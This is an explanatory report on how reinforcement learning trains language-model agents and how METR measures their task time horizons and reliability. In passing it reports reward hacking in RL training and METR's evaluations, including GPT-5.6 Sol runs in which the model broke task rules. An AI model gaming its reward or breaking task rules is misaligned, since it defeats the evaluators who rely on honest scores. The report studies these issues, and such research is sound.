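# When language-model agents will be dependable, and how efficiently reinforcement learning trains them

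## What is a language-model agent, and how does reinforcement learning train it?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model's output leads to an action, the result comes back as text, and the model uses that text to produce its next output. On its own, a language model only continues text, taking in a sequence of tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one) and producing more of them. In the loop, it can use the same ability to edit a software project, search the web or run an experiment. Developers train models to act this way largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts, a scorer grades each one, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Two related questions are how soon agents will finish long tasks dependably and whether models learn too little from each RL attempt to get there.

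Engineers argued for years over what the word "agent" means. After crowdsourcing 211 definitions on Twitter, the software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) Business people often use the word to mean a replacement for a member of staff, but that definition assumes the program can do the job, which is still in dispute. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the engineers' idea of an agent as the model plus a harness. The harness, or scaffold, is the ordinary software around the model that builds the prompt, calls the tools and keeps track of the task's state.

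### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses a small task to describe the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the software. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model first outputs a tool call, a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the command and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model can make further tool calls to edit the file and inspect the result. The loop stops when the model outputs an ordinary message with no tool call, reporting that the diagram has been added.

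The model retains nothing between calls, so the prompt has to serve as its memory, and it grows with each pass through the loop. Hundreds of tool calls can fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. The closing message marks the end of the loop, but the task may be unfinished. In Bolin's example, the user looks at the diagram and finds something missing.

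### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports pretraining two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but has not been rewarded for finishing tasks. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same next-token training to examples of good answers or good behaviour, and RL follows. DeepSeek applied fine-tuning and RL to its base model separately for each domain, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then merged the resulting specialists by distillation, training a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the single model had produced.

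RL needs a score, and the easiest reliable kind to produce is a verifiable reward, which a program can compute. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran code against test cases. The company avoided using a neural network as the scorer for these tasks because large-scale RL tends to find outputs that such a scorer rates highly but that aren't good, a problem researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL.

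When a model is trained on a mathematics problem, it produces one long answer and receives one score. In agent training, a rollout, meaning one complete attempt from the prompt to the final score, also includes every tool call and its result. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, similarly distinguishes a single decision from a sequence of decisions in a partly hidden environment. *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, describes a model pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens and then trained with RL in both real and synthetic environments.

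How well RL works depends on the model's earlier training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared two base models, one pretrained with agentic data, such as records of tool use, and one without. Both received the same fine-tuning before RL. The one that had seen agentic data was more stable during RL and ended up performing better. A likely reason is that RL can only reinforce successes that the model already sometimes produces, as the arithmetic of a single update shows.

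### One update, step by step

Most RL for language models uses a policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of the actions in high-scoring rollouts and lowers it for the others. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, give the standard formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) · Â(sₖ, aₖ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and J is its expected reward. The policy π gives the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model, the action can be the next token and the situation all the text so far. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. The advantage, Â, measures how much better the action turned out than some baseline. The parameters move in the direction of ∇ log π if the advantage is positive, and in the opposite direction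 if it is negative.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute because it runs the model several times on the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. For example, if the model attempts a coding task eight times and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, the baseline is the fraction of attempts that pass.

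1. The current model attempts the task eight times. Its sampling is partly random, so the rollouts differ.
2. The tests pass for two rollouts and fail for six. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.
3. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
4. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.
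5. Every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters accordingly. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in one go, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

Two successes at +1.73 balance six failures at −0.58, so the update is purely a comparison between successes and failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves this for rewards of 0 or 1, ignoring clipping and the penalty. If k of G rollouts succeed, the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, times the difference between the average direction of the successes and the average direction of the failures. The multiplier is largest when half the rollouts succeed.

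| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | none |

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every difference is zero, so the reward doesn't change the parameters and the computation used for the rollouts is wasted. Eight successes have the same effect. If the pass rate (the probability that one rollout succeeds) is p, the probability that a group of eight all succeed or all fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 10% at a pass rate of 25%, 66% at 5%, and 92% at 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B.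 They found that 44% of the problems would yield no update in groups of eight, and 17% would yield none in groups of 64. The model had solved about 11% of the problems in either all or none of 64 recorded attempts. Bay and Yearick say no group size would help with these, which is a little strong, since 64 attempts can't distinguish a pass rate of zero from one of 0.1%.

Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation. Without the division, a single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65, so hard tasks count for less. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the initially hardest quarter of tasks reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Each simulated "model" was a single adjustable probability per task, so the gap may be quite different in a real network.

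The update is also crude because it gives every step in a rollout the same value. A failed rollout may contain twenty sensible steps and one bad one, and all of them get −0.58. Sensible steps appear more often in successful rollouts, but it takes many rollouts for the updates to favor them on balance. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when training agents to write machine-learning programs. A program that did everything right except for saving its output in the wrong place scored no better than one that failed to load the data.

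### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much performance improves per unit of data. In RL, that unit can be at least three things: an example (a distinct task in the training set), a rollout, or an environment step (a single action and its result). Compute efficiency is how much performance improves per unit of computation, regardless of the data used. People who disagree about whether RL is efficient often have different units in mind.

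A training run can use far more rollouts than examples. Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, which makes about 5.3 million rollouts in total. But the run went through its question set only 1.6 times, which implies roughly 208,000 distinct questions. Counting rollouts instead of examples therefore makes the run appear to use about 25 times as much data. The compute needed for a rollout also varies. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the maximum length of an answer doubled late in training, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

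*DAPO* (2025) uses a popular remedy for groups without contrast. The trainer discards prompts on which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed, and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed groups. Every update then has a learning signal, so the model reaches a given performance in fewer updates, but each update requires more rollouts. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the "steps" on published training curves usually count updates, and the number of sampling steps can be five times as large. It also gives the expected number of rollouts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, about 20 at 5%, and about 100 at 1%.

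*MR-IQA-2* (2026) measured this tradeoff in training a model to judge image quality. Resampling gave somewhat better results over the same number of passes through the data, but it took 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more training time. The team went back to plain GRPO because resampling took too long.

The number of environment steps is also an unreliable measure of computation, because some actions take much longer than others. One of the agents that Yang and colleagues trained could try a simple statistical model that ran in under a second or a slower one that scored slightly higher (0.65 against 0.64). Fast actions finish more often in a given hour, so they contributed more updates, and the agent settled on the faster, slightly worse model.

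### Practical agents, and why the two questions belong together

Here, an agent is practical if its failures are rare enough that delegating a task and checking the result takes less time than doing the task oneself. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, describing it to the agent takes d hours, checking the result takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the work by hand, delegating takes d + c + (1 − p)T hours on average, so it saves time when p is greater than (d + c)/T. For a four-hour task with fifteen minutes of description and forty-five of checking, a success rate just above 25% is enough. If checking takes three hours, which is plausible for unfamiliar code, the agent has to succeed more than 81% of the time. The required rate is higher still if some failures get past the check and do damage. A person does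 have to check the work because, as Willison points out, people remain accountable for it.

The tasks most worth delegating are often long, but agents may learn less from them per unit of compute. A long rollout uses far more computation than a short one, yet with a pass-or-fail reward it still ends in one score, which carries at most one bit of information. A long task also has more places to go wrong, so a model new to it will tend to have a low pass rate, and there will be more groups of rollouts in which every rollout fails, yielding no update. If agents do learn less from longer tasks, each extension of an agent's time horizon (roughly, the length of task it can complete, in human working time) would require more training than the last, and progress on long tasks might slow. Better pretraining could counteract this, since it can raise the pass rate before RL begins.

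## How long are the tasks that agents can complete?

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would take. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart of these horizons the most famous in AI. The best model's 50% horizon was about four minutes in March 2023 and about twelve hours in February 2026. In November 2026, METR found that the horizon was still growing exponentially. By then, though, the best agents could do most of METR's older tasks, so the horizon's length is much less certain than its rapid growth.

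It makes sense to measure tasks by how long they take humans because agents often struggle to string many steps together, even when they have the skills and knowledge for each step (METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). In METR's first set of tasks, the time an expert needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR explains its method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that it updates as it tests new models.

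1. METR gathers tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.
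3. METR chooses a scaffold for the model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks.
4. The agent attempts each task in a larger, separate set six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacking and rescore them if necessary.
5. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that, here, falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones.
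6. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so it treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from eight hours to sixteen. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An imaginary agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 would have a predicted success rate of 94% on a 15-minute task, 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon would be one hour. If β were 2, success would fall more sharply around the four-hour mark, and the 80% horizon would be two hours.

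METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, although the 80% horizon is always shorter. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without having to redo it.

Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length, which the smooth curve doesn't show. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when it estimated the model's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate at a given length mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and only partly chance on each attempt.

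The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, though people often take them to be how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. Running all night doesn't show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon, since it may have spent the night on something a person could do in twenty minutes.

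A long task, in METR's sense, is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people (or copies of a model) could split them up.

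### From seconds to hours

In the March 2025 paper, METR found that the time horizon of the best available model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Many of the revisions and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The estimated growth in time horizons for recent years was faster with the new tasks than with the old ones.

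| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period are nearly identical partly because METR reused the original estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. In the later periods, the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. For example, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. But the doubling time also shortens down each column, where the tasks stay the same. That is better evidence that progress did speed up, although the later rows are based on fewer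 models.

METR calculated those figures before March 3, 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Lee's figures come from the following month:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
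| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These rounded numbers show the same pattern. The horizon's doubling time was about six months between GPT-4 and o1, a little under four months between o1 and GPT-5, and about three months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the model's result as roughly 16 hours. METR noted on the chart the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best read as near or above the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure.

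### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. If the agent succeeds at nearly everything, the results give a minimum for its horizon but barely limit how high it could be. This had already happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Lee reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent jump from GPT-5.2 might have been noise. David Rein, a METR researcher, said at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

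Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the other 26. The additional tasks lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. That is still a wide margin, and later models are stronger.

When few tasks are informative, a small choice about scoring can greatly change the estimated time horizon. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model broke the rules. The horizon was 11.3 hours (with an interval of 5 to 40 hours) if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding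 the runs had left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well have been the best available judgment, but because it relies partly on the trend, it isn't new evidence for the trend.

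### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Even with plenty of long tasks, a time horizon can only be as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. METR treats each task's human time as known, although it may be an estimate or come from only a handful of attempts. METR also leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to see how much these choices affect the results.

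Errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks affect the horizons considerably, but have little effect on how fast they grow. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than one would judge from the successful attempts alone. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a twelve-hour horizon could become anything from about five hours to about 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

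If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon goes up by a factor of 2.3, but the time between doublings stays the same. The growth rate can change only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that it might, because METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short ones, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

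The agent's setup also affects the level. When METR moved to different testing software, it reran some models on its old tasks. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. These differences are well within the margins of error, and METR found no sign of a systematic problem with particular tasks. Still, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them.

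A more basic worry is that METR's curve assumes ten times the human time always means the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models with item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI from the data, without assuming a straight line.

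The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task is therefore not much harder for a model than a 2-minute one, but a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version of the horizons also more accurately predicted results that weren't used in the fitting.

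This mostly weakens the older part of the trend, because the models that crossed the flat stretch were released between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. Their progress was slower than what came later, even though their stretch was easier to cross, so the recent acceleration would look larger if it were measured in difficulty instead of hours. The doubt about recent progress comes from the shortage of long tasks, which a better curve can't fix.

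### Clean tasks and other kinds of work

All of this concerns METR's own tasks, which differ from ordinary work in ways that tend to favor the agent. For example, the people METR times are new to each project, as a new hire or a freelancer would be, so they take longer than someone who already knows it. Suppose a bug takes a newcomer two hours to fix and the program's regular maintainer half an hour. METR would count this as a two-hour task, but an agent that fixes the bug saves the maintainer only half an hour, minus the time needed to explain the problem and check the fix. METR warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

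METR's tasks are also cleaner than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own published list of the differences. Because a program has to score the result, the tasks leave little room for open-ended work or value judgments. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. They seldom have to be careful with a limited resource, and mistakes have serious consequences in few of the tasks.

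In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. A colleague may send back code that passes every test. Results inside companies are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents had a 46% success rate on its own research tasks of two to four hours.

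Witkin goes further and argues that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Witkin objects that the tasks are artificial and that the human times come from a small, biased group of METR's peers. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the objection about people casts doubt on the length of the horizon, but much less on its growth. The objection about tasks is harder to answer, because if agents improve quickly at clean tasks and slowly at messy ones, even careful tests on clean tasks won't reveal the difference.

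METR has compared horizons across several domains and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If agents' horizon in some field were a hundredth of their horizon in software, a twelve-hour horizon in software would correspond to about seven minutes in that field, which would be between six and seven doublings behind. If both horizons grew at the same rate, the lag would be about two and a half years at a doubling time of 131 days, or three and a half years at 196 days. A twelve-hour horizon measured in software may therefore be badly wrong for fields that are not closely related to it.

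### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

METR's most recent measurements address both the shortage of long tasks and the narrowness of the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's tests of public models and finds that abilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the older ones, and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

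Some of the new tasks require judgment and give the agent no quick way to tell whether its approach is working. Newsroom America describes two. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The second task resembles one that METR had used two months before. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of rated conceptual arguments and on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In the speedrun, an agent can repeatedly change the program, run it and time it to see whether the change helped. But when an agent judges how good an argument is, the only check is whether its view agrees with that of people who have thought about the argument.

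RL has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where rewards are verifiable. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show, as with the choice of a new research direction. METR's older tasks were all scored automatically, so we would expect the horizon on them to grow fast if RL works well with verifiable rewards. That growth leaves open how far the skills carry over to work without such rewards. According to Newsroom America, how far they carry over is the central question about the update, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

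Models are getting better at the judgment tasks too. A year earlier, METR had rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar"; newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can barely meet METR's standard and still not be one that its staff would want to use.

This improvement doesn't belong on the same chart as the time horizon, because the ratings have no units and the gap between "clearly below" and "borderline above the bar" can't be expressed in doublings. A researcher also has to read and judge each design, so running many trials takes a lot of researchers' time, and researchers may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

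## Why is succeeding half the time not enough?

An agent working on tasks at its 50% horizon fails as often as it succeeds, so someone has to check every result and redo about half of them. For most delegated work, the more useful number is the task length at which failures are rare. That length can be a small fraction of the 50% horizon, because a long task gives the agent many chances to make a mistake.

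### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability q, and a single failed step makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing the task is then qⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes about one in three 100-step tasks, but about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps. Making a tenth as many errors lets it handle tasks ten times as long at about the same success rate. It would need to get 99.999% of its steps right to finish 1,000-step tasks 99% of the time.

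Real agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. A coding agent that runs the tests after each change will often notice when it has broken something. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting mistake, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. If it repairs 99 out of 100, the chance is 90%. But the agent can only repair a mistake if it has some sign of the mistake and can undo the action. A code change that fails a test meets both conditions, while an email to the wrong customer may meet neither. An unnoticed mistake can also make later ones more likely by taking the agent into situations it hasn't been trained on, a familiar problem in imitation learning.

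### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's results. It is hard to say what counts as a step, so Ord measured tasks in human time and assumed a constant hazard rate. This means that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human work. Success then declines exponentially with task length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does over time, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life:

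S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

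For p = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For p = 0.99, it is 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. The 99% horizon would need about six doublings to reach twelve hours, which would take about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that Ord used, or a little over two years at 131 days.

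Two models fit METR's data about equally well, and only one treats a long task as a chain of subtasks. Ord took that model's rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are such chains and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* presents the other model, which treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, so a longer task is like a stronger chess opponent. Its simplest version is METR's logistic curve with a β of 1, which puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon.

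### Do the measured horizons fit?

Measured pairs of 50% and 80% horizons provide a direct test. Ord gives a pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives one for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, and the 50% horizon is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

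| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 52 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 9 min | 0.19 |

The model does reasonably well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also does well for o3 and GPT-5 on METR's original tasks, where the slopes estimated in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) imply ratios of 0.27 and 0.29. It is badly wrong for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is less than a third of the prediction. On the newer tasks, Zhao's slopes imply ratios of 0.25 or less for nine of the ten leading models.

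Some of the discrepancy comes from how METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve becomes shallower to fit these failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR also gave every model's curve the same slope, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the other curves it tested. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 0.19, still well below 0.32.

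Another possibility is that the risk of failure, or hazard, falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard falls over time if a number, κ, is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton suggests that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later because they are better at correcting errors. This persuaded Ord, who abandoned the constant hazard rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

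However, the same curve can appear even if the hazard is constant within every task. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its 50% horizon across all tasks is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Most of the long tasks it completes are from the easier half, so the risk seems to fall with length. Zhao proves that horizon curves of the usual shape are consistent even with a hazard that rises during each task.

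If each task has its own constant hazard, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task of the same kind. Requiring all four runs to succeed should therefore cut the 50% horizon to a quarter, however much tasks differ. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao summarizes, found that this requirement cut METR's horizons by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

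Zhao's own estimates from repeated runs show no evidence of a falling hazard, and for five leading models on METR's original tasks they are evidence against a constant or falling one. A rising hazard would fit compounding errors, but it would also fit tasks whose difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need for them. The result is also fragile, because on the newer tasks it disappears for all ten leading models if Zhao keeps only the tasks on which METR timed people. Testing the same task at several lengths would help to distinguish the two explanations, but METR's data don't include such tests.

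This disagreement matters most at very high success rates. If an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes under a constant hazard, seven minutes under the simplest difficulty-rating model, and 37 seconds under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Ord notes that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even in software, nobody knows what length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

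### Average success and consistency

Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. Suppose one always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of success on every task. If each agent attempts every task four times, the first succeeds all four times on 90% of tasks, and the second on only about 66%. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

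Researchers write pass^k for the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k for the probability that at least one does. The second agent's pass@4 is 99.99%, so it would look nearly perfect on a test that counts only the best of several attempts. Pass@k is a sensible measure if a program can pick out the successful attempt, as a proof checker can. Without such a program, pass^k is closer to what a user needs.

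METR's results fall between these two extremes. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. So trying again helps less than the average success rate suggests, because an agent that has failed a task once will often fail it again.

Even top models are inconsistent on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, arranged in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the test required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged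 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five got at least one success in every family when given four chances, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't always use them successfully.

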